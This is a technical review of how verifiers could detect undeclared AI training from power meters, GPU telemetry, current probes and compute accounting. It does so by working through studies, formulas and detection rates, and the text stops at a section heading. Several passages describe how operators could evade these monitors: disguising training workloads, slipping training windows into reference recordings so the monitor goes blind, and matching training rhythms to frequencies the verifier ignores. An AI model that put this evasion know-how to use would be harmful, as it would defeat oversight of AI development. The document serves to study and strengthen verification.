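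A meter on the GPU's supply cable gives the most detail. One such meter, PowerSensor3, can show individual stages of a program. But the parts alone would cost up to €1 million for 10,000 GPUs, and someone would have to install a meter inside every server. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) makes the same objection to external meters on large clusters. Many training servers also use GPU modules that draw power from the circuit board, so they have no supply cable to meter.

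A meter at the server's power inlet is easier to install, but it also measures fans, network cards and the main processor. Kocher and colleagues subtracted the power that their server's chips reported from the inlet reading, which left 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W under a heavy processor and memory test. An auditor who subtracts a fixed allowance for the rest of the server could therefore be wrong by 158 W, more than a fifth of an H100's full power.

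Power drawn by parts other than the GPU can also be useful evidence. The 2026 study of nine NVML counters, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 49 workloads on a desktop workstation connected to an ordinary smart plug. For normal workloads, the plug read 68 to 80 W more than the GPU reported. For some of the disguised workloads, the gap was 180 to 230 W because the CPU was also busy. NVML doesn't measure the CPU, so an auditor with only GPU telemetry would have missed the difference.

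Racks often have meters already, but the operator owns them and they have biases. At Meta, each rack's power supplies measure their own input, average it over a second, and log a value every few seconds. These values were consistently higher than readings from an oscilloscope on the rack's input and from sensors on the panel. Ardestani and colleagues suspect that the power supplies err on the high side for safety. The team now uses the 70th percentile of each minute's values, which came closest to the panel sensors' readings. An operator can change the reported figure by choosing a different statistic, so a verifier should specify the statistic in advance.

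Two sets of power meters are hard to compare unless they measure the same run, as tests on the Kuma cluster at EPFL, a Swiss university, show. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, measured the same benchmark first with meters in the racks and later with meters on the power rails above them. At the GPUs' full power setting, the average was 274 kW in the first campaign and 292 kW in the second. They attribute the 6% gap to extra equipment on the rails, such as cooling fans, and to noise and sampling errors in the rack data. But staff had also replaced faulty parts on some GPUs between the campaigns, and the cluster ran about 3% faster in the second, so part of the gap was probably a real increase in power draw.

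Their rail meters had no network connection, and the clocks on two of the four were about two seconds behind. The team aligned the records using the mains frequency, which varies slightly over time but is the same on every rail. These variations could also help to expose replayed data. An old power trace would contain the frequency variations from when it was recorded, and the verifier could compare them with its own recording for the claimed time, taken from any socket on the same grid.

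A meter at the utility connection covers everything in the building, including servers missing from the inventory. The Meta site uses about 1.8 kW per GPU once networks, cooling and other equipment are included. An undeclared hall of 10,000 similar GPUs would therefore raise the site's load by about 18 MW, or 12%, which is easy to detect. A few hundred extra GPUs would be hidden by daily changes in cooling power, which depends on the weather. Grid meters also don't measure power from on-site generators or batteries, so the verifier has to know about every power source.

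### From power to computing

Even a perfect meter measures only power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a perfect power record would fail to rule out. They start from a simple model of a chip's power at any moment:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is overhead, the power the chip draws for everything else. If r and P₀ were fixed, the verifier could subtract P₀ from the measured power and divide by r to find how much computing took place.

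On an NVIDIA A100, the team measured values of r from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of this variation comes from the number format, because multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more energy than multiplying 8-bit ones. The values being multiplied changed r by a factor of 1.9. The chip's voltage, which the team couldn't control, probably adds another factor of 1.5.

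Different workloads can produce the same power trace. A chip that draws 300 W, including 100 W of overhead, could be doing 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule.

Kimpson and colleagues measure this ambiguity with β (beta), the largest amount of hidden computing that the power trace can't exclude, divided by the most operations the machine could have done in the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could hide computing equal to a tenth of the machine's maximum for that period.

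Two limits determine β. One is energy. Let D be the number of declared operations and X the number of hidden ones. The total energy is then

E = dD + cX + W

where d is the energy per declared operation, c the energy per hidden operation and W the overhead energy. The verifier knows only that d lies between d₁ and d₂, and W between W₁ and W₂. Honest work could use as much as d₂D + W₂, so the verifier can raise an alarm only above that level. In the worst case, the declared work and the overhead are both as cheap as possible, and hidden work uses up the difference:

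X ≤ [(d₂ − d₁)D + (W₂ − W₁)] / c

Here c is the lowest energy that a hidden operation could cost. Dividing by the machine's capacity K, and writing h for the share of capacity that the declared work uses (D/K), gives

β ≤ h(d₂ − d₁)/c + (W₂ − W₁)/(cK)

By this limit, β grows with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about its cost.

The other limit is capacity. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the machine's time, so hidden work has at most the remaining 1 − h. If hidden operations run g times as fast as declared ones, then

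β ≤ g(1 − h)

Spare capacity and the cover provided by reported work both limit how much hidden work a machine can run, and the smaller limit applies. A fully busy machine has no spare capacity and an idle one offers little cover, so the most work can be hidden at some load in between.

### The size of the gap

For an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues measured d between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, overhead between 60 and 101 W, and c as low as 0.51 picojoules. Hidden work in 8-bit numbers can run twice as fast, so g is 2. The chip can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

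The worst case comes when declared work uses 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. Doing that work honestly could take anywhere from 144 to 287 W, which leaves 143 W unexplained. The overhead adds another 41 W, for a total of 184 W. That is enough for about 360 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each, which is about as many as the chip could do in the remaining 58% of its time. Dividing this hidden rate by 312 trillion gives β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the hidden operations are faster than the declared ones.

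This is an upper bound because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use the least possible energy at once, which may be impossible. To find out how much of the gap is real, the team ran pairs of workloads on another A100. The workloads in each pair used the same energy and did the same declared work, but one also did hidden work. In the best case for a cheater, the hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity, while the formula gives 0.72 at that level of declared work. Under the team's assumptions, the worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

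The verifier can lower β by learning more, or by making assumptions about the cheater. Each row below adds a condition to the ones above it:

| Condition | β |
|---|---|
| The verifier has a perfect meter and checks the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It re-runs the declared work on its own hardware, with the operator's clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two layers from a real language model | 0.071 |
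| The chip is in use throughout, so its overhead can't fall to that of a cold, idle chip | 0.059 |

A verifier can't meet the second condition today because chips don't attest their clock speeds, no rule fixes them, and nobody has a working method to measure them from outside, though an antenna beside the rack might do it. Without the clock speed, re-running the work barely helps, and β stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the two sides' hardware differs by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but for chips from different makers the team considers a difference of 0.2 picojoules, which would raise β to about 0.54.

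The verifier has to assume the third condition, which concerns the cheater, but the assumption has a sensible basis. The lowest energy per operation, 0.51 picojoules, came from multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. The two layers from a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. If the verifier makes this assumption but has only the meter and the format check, the same formula gives a β of about 0.40. That is probably a fairer starting point than 1.16 if the concern is hidden work with a useful result, although other useful work may use less energy per operation than those two layers.

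On a cluster of 100,000 A100s, even 0.059 corresponds to the full output of 5,900 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in about 63 days. This is only a rough guide, because Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread declared work across the chips.

The formula also suggests that meters work best on chips declared either idle or fully busy. For a chip declared idle, h is zero and only the overhead term remains, so β is about 0.05 with hidden work at 2.53 picojoules. For a chip declared fully busy, β is zero if the declared work really ran. Power readings can't confirm that it did, so the verifier has to check the declaration separately, for example by re-running some of the work.

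All these values come from one GPU model, and the team read the energy from the chip's own NVML counter, not from an outside meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, so the team used the ±5% figure from NVIDIA's documentation for much older chips. A meter outside the server would also include cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the overhead range and raise β.

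### Finding training by its rhythm

β depends only on total energy. A record of how power changes from moment to moment may also show what kind of work a site is doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues try to detect large training runs this way, using one meter for a whole facility. They tested the method entirely on simulated power traces, so its detection rates describe a model of a data centre and not a real one.

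Because all the chips in a training run compute and then exchange results together, the facility's power drops roughly once a second. A site answering users' requests (inference) doesn't have this regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training traces using a published model based on measurements, with power dropping about 30% in each exchange phase. They built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real traces.

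The rhythm is harder to detect when its frequency drifts. A slow server or a congested network link can cause this by changing the length of a step for minutes or hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady and 59% when its frequency drifted by 0.1 Hz.

The team therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It works on five minutes of power data at a time:

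1. Cut the trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. For each piece, calculate how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical level in that piece.
3. Find the path through the 36 pieces, one frequency per piece, with the highest total strength, after subtracting a penalty for every jump between frequencies.
4. Report training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of simulated inference traces reach.

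The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path without trying all 23^36 possibilities. It detected every run at drifts of up to 0.4 Hz and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested.

Besides taking at least two samples a second, the meter must average each one over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, which smooth out a one-second rhythm, the detection rate fell to 32%, even at 20 samples a second. The half-second limit rules out most of the readings described above, since Kuma's rail meters, Meta's rack power supplies and the H100's default reading all average over one second. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius could supply rack data only every 20 seconds or every minute. A verifier would probably have to install its own meter or change the settings of an existing one.

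To avoid daily false alarms at every site, Kimpson and colleagues combine the five-minute results over a day. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated inference windows and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They convert each p to a factor of 1/(2√p) and raise an alarm when the product of the day's factors exceeds 1,000. A typical inference window has a p of 0.5 and a factor of 0.71, so the product tends to shrink. Two windows that scored higher than all 5,000 simulated ones would have factors of about 35 each, enough for an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the method raised three false alarms.

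They also simulated an operator who knows the method and tries to hide a run. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested across eight strategies. The most effective strategy they found hid 73% of windows. Over a day, the combined test still caught 87% of those runs, but some of the rest would probably escape however long the verifier watched. In a small experiment on real hardware, an operator using this strategy needed 93% more computing to reach the same training result. That experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, so the extra computing needed for a frontier model is unknown.

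Honest operators can trigger the alarm too. The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever its cause, and large batches of inference can produce one. A GPU's power controller can also produce one, and on a real A100 it oscillated at 0.31–0.45 Hz. Gravitational-wave researchers list the frequencies of known interference for each detector and discard signals that match. A verifier could do the same for each site, but an operator who knew the list could make its training cycle at a listed frequency. If the operator is allowed to do some training, the verifier also has to work out which run caused the alarm.

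A more serious problem is that data centres have good reason to smooth out the rhythm in their power draw, because large, regular swings can destabilise the grid. Operators may install batteries to do this, and Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate one large enough to remove the rhythm completely. They suggest metering the power between the battery and the chips, or metering the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

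Meta smooths its power with software running on the GPUs, so moving the meter wouldn't help. Ardestani and colleagues report that this software eliminated the training pulses on a region-wide cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%. This is evidence that training produces a visible rhythm at that scale and that an honest operator can remove it with little slowdown. One of the eight simulated strategies was similar, and the tracker still detected every run, so it might be able to detect a rhythm too faint to notice on a graph. Nobody has yet tried the tracker on power data from a site like Meta's. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test it with an outside meter on real multi-GPU training, but they don't yet have the hardware.

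## Testing detectors of undeclared training

A GPU has an error code for failing memory but none for undeclared training, so someone has to infer from readings such as power and temperature whether a chip is training a model. Kimpson and colleagues tried a tracker on simulated facility power that does this with a hand-written rule. Most other detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort recordings into categories. A classifier can fail on anything its examples did not include, so an auditor has to ask what the examples included and what the designers tested the classifier on.

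### Building and testing a classifier

Building one takes five steps:

1. Run workloads of known type and record the readings.
2. Cut the recordings into windows, typically 5 to 60 seconds long.
3. Turn each window into a list of numbers called features, such as the average power, how much it varied and how regularly it rose and fell.
4. Fit a model that predicts the type of workload from the features.
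5. Choose a threshold, the score above which a window counts as training.

A common choice for the fourth step is a random forest, which consists of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "did power vary by more than 10%?", and an algorithm picks the questions that best separate the labelled examples. The score is the share of trees that classify the workload as training. A lower score threshold catches more training but raises more false alarms.

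The test must use recordings that played no part in the fitting. Two windows from the same run are nearly identical, so if one goes into the fitting and the other into the test, a classifier can pass by matching near-copies. Researchers therefore hold out whole groups of recordings, and their choice of group determines what the result shows:

| Group held out | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
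| Whole runs | The classifier recognises new runs of familiar work |
| One AI model | It also works on a model missing from its examples |
| One type of GPU | It also works on new hardware |
| One disguise | It also works on a trick that its designers did not foresee |

A verifier who suspects deception should care most about the last row.

### Nine counters on nine GPU models

The broadest test so far comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They polled nine NVML counters once a second and calculated 166 features for each 30-second window.

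A detector can't reliably identify training just from the ratio of arithmetic to bytes fetched from memory. Training has a high ratio, but in one study, 101 of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 had a ratio in the training range. A detector therefore needs to use how the readings change over time.

The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These figures include disguised jobs, but the fitting data usually contained other runs of the same disguise. Of the windows it flagged, 97.4% were training, in a test where slightly more than half of all windows were training. If only 1% of windows had been training, about 25% of the flags would have been correct at the same error rates.

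Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on GPU models it had not been fitted on. When they fitted it on eight models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was above 99% every time. Classifiers fitted on a single consumer card did far worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips.

The researchers then tried to evade their own classifier. In each of five rounds, they designed disguises aimed at the current version's weaknesses and retrained the classifier on the results. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

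| Round | Detected by the classifier from before the round | Detected after retraining, with the tested disguise left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The middle column is the better guide to how well detection works when an operator first tries a new disguise, because the right-hand column assumes that the verifier already has examples of similar ones. Retraining the detector on the tested disguise itself brought detection to 100% in every round, but a verifier can do that only after obtaining a recording of the disguise.

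In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. The ends of the 43–87% range are the averages for two families, one with three variants and one with eight. Across all disguises designed without that knowledge, the average for an unseen disguise was 95.2%.

### A current probe on one GPU

All nine counters pass through software that the operator may control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe that the operator's software can't control. They clamped a coil around an NVIDIA H200's power cable to pick up the magnetic field of the changing current, and sampled the signal about 10 million times a second for five seconds.

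They made ten recordings of each workload, 930 in all, covering 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier uses one random forest to separate AI from other work and a second to separate training from inference. It labelled 97% of the recordings correctly when tested on models that were not among its examples. Labelling every recording "training" would be correct 55% of the time.

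The high sampling rate was unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95%. A lower rate allows cheaper instruments and produces less data.

They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. The detection rates were:

| Disguise | Examples contain no disguises | Examples contain the other three | Examples contain all four, tested on a new model |
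|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Third | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Fourth | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Fourth, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

These ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over 17 models. The range 48–88% therefore shows the uncertainty in one average, whereas the 43% and 87% in Rahman and Tajdari's range are separate results for two families of disguise.

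The added rule looks for a brief dip in the GPU's current when it updates the model's weights at the end of a training step. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits the GPU during the update. It is too short to change features calculated over five seconds by much, so Gargiulo and Kulp average the current over every 20 milliseconds and compare the lowest average with the typical level. If the dip is deep enough and most of its signal lies below 10 kHz, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The frequency condition excludes idle moments, which also produce dips but have a different spectrum.

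There are two reasons to discount the figure of 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for the disguise that had beaten their classifier, then tested it on that same disguise, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different one. They also set the rule's threshold just high enough that it relabelled none of their inference and non-AI recordings, so it could not add false alarms there. When they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another. Adding 2.5 points would nearly double a rate like Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06%.

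### Comparing a chip with its declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training, and training disguised in a new way may not resemble any of them. Kimpson avoided this problem by checking instead whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared.

He used a similar coil to record 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was idling, prefill (reading a prompt) and decode (writing the answer piece by piece). He divided the recordings of this work, which form the reference, into two separate sets. He fitted an isolation forest to the first set. Its trees split the data at random, and a window gets a high score, marking it as unusual, if it takes few splits to separate from that set. He then set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the second set scored above it.

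The monitor scores a five-second window every second. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold and ends after five consecutive windows stay at or below it.

Kimpson tested the monitor on a day of recordings in which he had hidden 192 episodes of training, each lasting five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut off four of them. The monitor caught the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds from the first training step, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, and Kimpson counted those as caught only where the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

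An ordinary classifier fitted on the same chip also caught all 188 episodes, so the test doesn't show that the new method detects more. The new method's advantage is that it needs no examples of training. All 188 episodes used a single kind of disguise, and Kimpson's recordings did not include the kind that was hardest to detect in the other two studies. His perfect score is therefore not comparable with the 43% and 48–88% from those studies.

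An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may or may not be training. During undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the ordinary classifier raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The alarm could result from a mistake in the operator's declaration.

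The reverse approach builds the reference from training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* fits a verifier to power readings from training the Llama family of language models on a single GPU. Training Qwen, another family of language models, produced similar readings. Inference produced different readings, but so did training ResNet-50, an image classifier. A verifier using this reference would therefore not identify image training as training.

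Kimpson fitted two forest classifiers to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings, one with their disguises among the examples and one without, and tested both on his own recordings. The forest fitted without disguises flagged only 2.4% of declared prefill as training, but it missed every window of the disguise that most resembled declared work. The forest fitted with disguises caught that training but also flagged all declared prefill. Hardening a detector against disguises can therefore make it useless on permitted work that its examples don't cover. Differences between the two measuring set-ups may explain part of this, but a third forest, which Kimpson fitted to recordings made on his own GPU following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, also flagged all prefill and caught only 0.6% of the same disguise.

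### Loud and silent failures

Kimpson's method depends on its reference, so he damaged the reference on purpose to see what a verifier would notice.

If the operator declares decode, prefill and idle, but the inspectors record only decode, the monitor treats everything else as undeclared. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

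If inspectors leave idle recordings out of the fit but include them in the recordings that set the threshold, the idle windows get high scores because nothing like them is in the fit. The threshold then has to sit above most of those scores. In the test, it rose from 0.569 to 0.786, higher than the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, because of a mistake in sorting the recordings rather than any cheating.

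| Recordings in the fit | Recordings that set the threshold | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 caught | One in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | Almost constant when idle | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 missed | None | Silent |

From the alarm log alone, the first and third monitors look almost the same, and the broken one has the cleaner record.

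A positive control distinguishes a working monitor from one that is silent because of a fault. Kimpson gave both monitors recordings of undisguised training. The working monitor flagged 100% of the windows and the faulty one flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the fault.

### When the control passes and the monitor is still blind

The same control also fails to expose training data in the recordings that set the threshold. An operator might put it there by training secretly while the verifier records the declared work. Kimpson simulated this by adding windows of plain training to the recordings. Adding 18 windows to the 340 already there was enough to reduce detection of one disguise to zero. The monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of plain training, so an auditor who ran the control would have passed it.

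This happens because hidden training can score much closer to declared work than plain training does. In the working monitor, the threshold was 0.629 and that disguise's lowest score was 0.658. Resampling the threshold recordings gave thresholds as high as 0.641, which leaves a margin of 0.017. With a slightly higher threshold, the monitor can therefore miss the disguised training and still catch nearly all plain training.

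Contaminating the data used to fit the monitor produced a similar result. When plain training made up 7% of that data, the monitor flagged none of a full fine-tuning run, in which every weight of an existing model changes. It still flagged all of a run using LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights, so a verifier who tested it only on a LoRA run would have concluded that it worked.

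Controls and injected faults both have to resemble the cases they stand for. For Kimpson's monitor, a control must score as close to the declared work as the hidden training would.

An auditor needs a set of controls that ranges from plain training to the hardest disguises on record. The results should include each control's score as well as whether it passed, because a control that clears the threshold by a wide margin is weak evidence about work that would barely clear it. The auditor should also keep a record of every threshold the monitor has used. If the threshold jumped from 0.569 to 0.786 after a new recording session, the auditor would have good reason to look at what went into that session.

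Controls work best alongside a clean reference recording. Kimpson advises verifiers to witness the recording, so that the operator can't train during it, and to spread it over several days. When he built references from about four minutes of decode, the detector flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. With his full reference, which drew on several sessions, it flagged 0.6% of decode on the test day.

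### The alarm burden

Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce many false alarms on a large cluster. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so 10,000 GPUs produce 28.8 million windows a day. If none of the GPUs is training, a classifier with that rate flags about 880,000 windows a day.

No inspectorate could look into that many, so a verifier needs a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only if several windows in a short period are flagged. Say the verifier groups the windows in fives. If p is the chance of flagging a permitted window and errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are flagged is

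10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 3.06%, this is about 0.027%, or 1,600 false alarms a day across the cluster. Requiring all five windows to be flagged would cut that to about one a week, with little loss in the ability to detect a long run. Even if the classifier flagged only 43% of a disguised run's windows, all five would be flagged in about 1.5% of groups, which is eight or nine alarms per chip per day.

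That calculation is optimistic, because classifiers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same work. The 3.06% could come entirely from one type of permitted job that the classifier always gets wrong. Then about 306 of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm all day, and no persistence rule would help. The forest that flagged 100% of Kimpson's prefill made this kind of error. The remedy is to check that the job is what the operator says it is, then record it and add it to the classifier's examples.

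A detector can also miss the same run repeatedly. In some runs using the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the detector flagged only 1–7% of five-minute windows, compared with 1% for permitted work. Their day-long test flagged 44% of the 200 runs within the first hour, but for 25 runs the evidence did not grow on average, so waiting longer would not have helped.

A verifier can also add up evidence across chips, since a large training run needs many of them. If errors are independent, the classifier would falsely flag about 306 of 10,000 chips at any moment, give or take 17. If 500 of the chips then started a disguised run that the classifier flags 43% of the time, the number flagged would rise to about 506, far outside that range. But a change in customers' work that raised the false-alarm rate from 3% to 5% would increase the count about as much. The verifier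 therefore needs to know how much the false-alarm rate varies from day to day, which none of the three studies measured on a working cluster.

Even with its persistence rule, Kimpson's monitor raises an estimated one false alarm every 8.8 hours, which would mean about 27,000 a day across ten thousand chips. The estimate is very uncertain because the test day had only 0.475 hours of declared decode. No alarm occurred in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. If inspectors could handle ten alarms a day from those chips, the monitor could average at most one false alarm per 24,000 chip-hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 72,000 chip-hours without a false alarm, which is six days on a cluster the size of Lablup's but more than eight years on a single GPU.

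Politics partly determines how many alarms are tolerable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests. An AI agreement that allowed seven inspections a year would need to settle nearly every alarm without one, such as by asking the operator for an explanation, checking a second sensor or re-running the declared job.

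### Whether the operator knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing its classifier. If they are right, a verifier can normally expect to detect about 95% of new disguises, and 43% is an extreme case. In their work on facility power, Kimpson and colleagues instead assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings, its threshold and the meter's specification, and that the only unknown is the random noise in the readings.

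How much the party being checked should be assumed to know about the detector depends on who is checking whom. A cloud company that monitors its customers doesn't have to tell them how. Two rival states would each receive the detector as a condition of the agreement, without having to infiltrate the other, because neither would accept accusations based on a program it could not examine. A company facing a fine from its own regulator would probably demand to see the evidence too. In any case, Rahman and Tajdari publish their classifier and invite others to defeat it, so a verifier who used it unchanged would be in the fifth round from the first day.

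It is therefore safer to assume that the operator knows the method, just as cryptographers design systems to stay secure when the attacker knows everything except the key. A verifier that samples chips could keep a similar secret, such as which chips it will examine and when, but a monitor that watches every chip all the time has no schedule to hide. The verifier can also retrain the classifier regularly on new examples. In the fifth round, the best disguise escaped the old classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected it 43–87% of the time, and 100% of the time once the examples included the disguise itself.

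Rahman and Tajdari also argue that disguising a run is uneconomic at frontier scale, and the slowdowns of 28% to 69% that Gargiulo and Kulp measured partly support this. Slowdowns that large would hurt a company racing its competitors, but a government that badly wanted one particular model might accept them. The argument is therefore weakest for the operators of most concern under a treaty.

Even a detector that works perfectly may give too coarse a result. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes that both sides are rival states with the most advanced capabilities, and expects that knowing the split between training and inference would reveal little about whether an operator is following more specific rules. It calls instead for tamper-proof evidence of individual workloads. Power bounds of the kind discussed above have a similar limitation, since they limit how much hidden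 computing could have taken place but don't show what it was.

### From one GPU to a cluster

Gargiulo and Kulp tested one H200. Kimpson also tested one, with a model of only 168 million parameters. Nobody has shown that a classifier fitted to current from one H200 works on another. Rahman and Tajdari's results across nine GPU models are encouraging, but they come from slow counters, not a current probe. Their largest machines had eight GPUs, all made by NVIDIA, and they did not test chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

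Scale might make training easier to detect, because chips leave traces when they exchange data that a single chip doesn't produce. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, even when the examples their detector learned from didn't include the disguise being tested. Kimpson and colleagues report that the training rhythm on a single A100 changed its power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, because the card never had to wait for others.

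However, false alarms are likely to be more common in a real data centre, which serves many customers at once and runs many kinds of job. Rahman and Tajdari did not test multi-user inference or large data-processing jobs. Kimpson's reference covered one model. An operator serving a hundred would have to declare them all, and Kimpson did not measure how the work of recording a reference grows with the length of the declaration.

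The cost of the instruments and the volume of data they produce are also problems. Kimpson's set-up produces about 35 gigabytes of samples per GPU per day, or 345 terabytes for 10,000 GPUs. A verifier would have to process the samples on site, keep only the scores, and protect the computer that does the processing. He did not test whether one probe could cover several GPUs, which would reduce both the cost and the data.

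The next experiments are still small. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes Rahman's follow-up project, which will monitor six consumer graphics cards with a thermal camera, microphones, a current coil and magnetic sensors.

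## Matching reported compute against declared work

A verifier can use compute accounting to limit undeclared training without being able to recognise it. The operator declares every job that ran on its chips, and if those jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time, little is left for anything else.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide this matching into three steps. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. They warn that this argument is hard to make with most ways of classifying a chip's work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate problem. The registry covers only chips that the verifier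 already knows about, so the list of chips has to come from purchase records and serial numbers, as it does for polling.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders can verify the amount of compute, and its split between training and inference, now or in the near future. This is part of compute's appeal to lawmakers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes earlier work that recommends compute because it "can be verified by external actors". How well outsiders can verify it depends on a few numbers in two short formulas.

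### The two formulas

The hardware gives one estimate of how much computing took place:

compute = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves on a real job. NVML also reports a figure called utilisation, but it measures the share of time the chip was busy. A chip can be busy all day while working at 40% of its peak speed, so an operator who puts NVML's 100% into the formula will overstate the compute by a factor of 2.5.

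The work itself gives another estimate. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 14.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. To find out how much chip time a declared job explains, the verifier turns the hardware formula round:

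chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achieved utilisation)

### One month on 20,000 chips

Say a cluster has 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. In 30 days it has 14.4 million chip-hours to account for. At 40% utilisation, one chip does 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The operator declares:

| Declared use | Operations | Utilisation | Chip-hours explained |
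|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 1.15 × 10^25 | 40% | 8.0 million |
| Answering users | 1.94 × 10^24 | 15% | 3.6 million |
| Experiments | 1.08 × 10^24 | 25% | 1.2 million |
| Idle or under repair | none | none | 0.7 million |
| Total | | | 13.5 million |

That leaves 0.9 million chip-hours unaccounted for, equal to 1,250 chips running all month. At 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the same gap appeared every month, a hidden run could pass 10^25 FLOP in eight months.

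A gap between reported compute and declared work may have an innocent cause, such as test jobs that nobody logged, but the verifier can work out in advance how large a gap to tolerate. To keep a hidden run below 10^25 FLOP over a year, the unexplained time must stay under about 580,000 chip-hours a month, which is 4% of this cluster. The tolerable share shrinks as clusters grow. It would be 0.4% for a cluster of 200,000 chips, and few operators keep logs that complete.

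### Where the estimates drift

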